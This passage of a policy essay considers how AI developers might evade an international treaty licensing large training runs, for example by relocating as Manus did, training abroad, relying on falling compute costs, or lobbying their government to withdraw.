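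People are harder to control than chips, but governments have tried. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and within days some suppliers withdrew their American staff. A similar rule could stop American engineers from working on unlicensed training abroad. It would not apply to foreign engineers who had already left the country, taking much of what they knew with them.

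Small companies do move. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in 2025. It had only about a hundred employees and ran its product on other companies' models, so it had no large data centres to leave behind. The move did not end Chinese oversight. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export rules.

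A large developer may not need to move, because it can rent computing power abroad. A treaty that made members license only the training on their own territory would not cover models trained there, so members would have to license what their companies train anywhere, including through foreign subsidiaries. The United States already applies its sanctions on Cuba and Iran this way. An American developer could then escape the licensing requirement only by becoming a foreign company, and it would still want American customers and investors.

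Binding developers' home states would therefore be enough for now to control the largest training runs, if the United States and China both took part and the countries that make chips refused to supply any country that offered developers a haven. This approach will become less effective as training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a given model falls tenfold every two years, a run that needs 100,000 chips today could need about 1,000 in four years. Those chips would use 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building can supply, and a company could move them with a few dozen staff.

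Until then, a large developer that wants to escape a treaty can do so more cheaply by persuading its government to leave than by moving. An American company would mainly have to convince the president, who can probably withdraw the country without a vote in Congress. A lobbying campaign would cost far less than $3 billion in chips, and if it succeeded, the company could keep its data centres, staff and customers.
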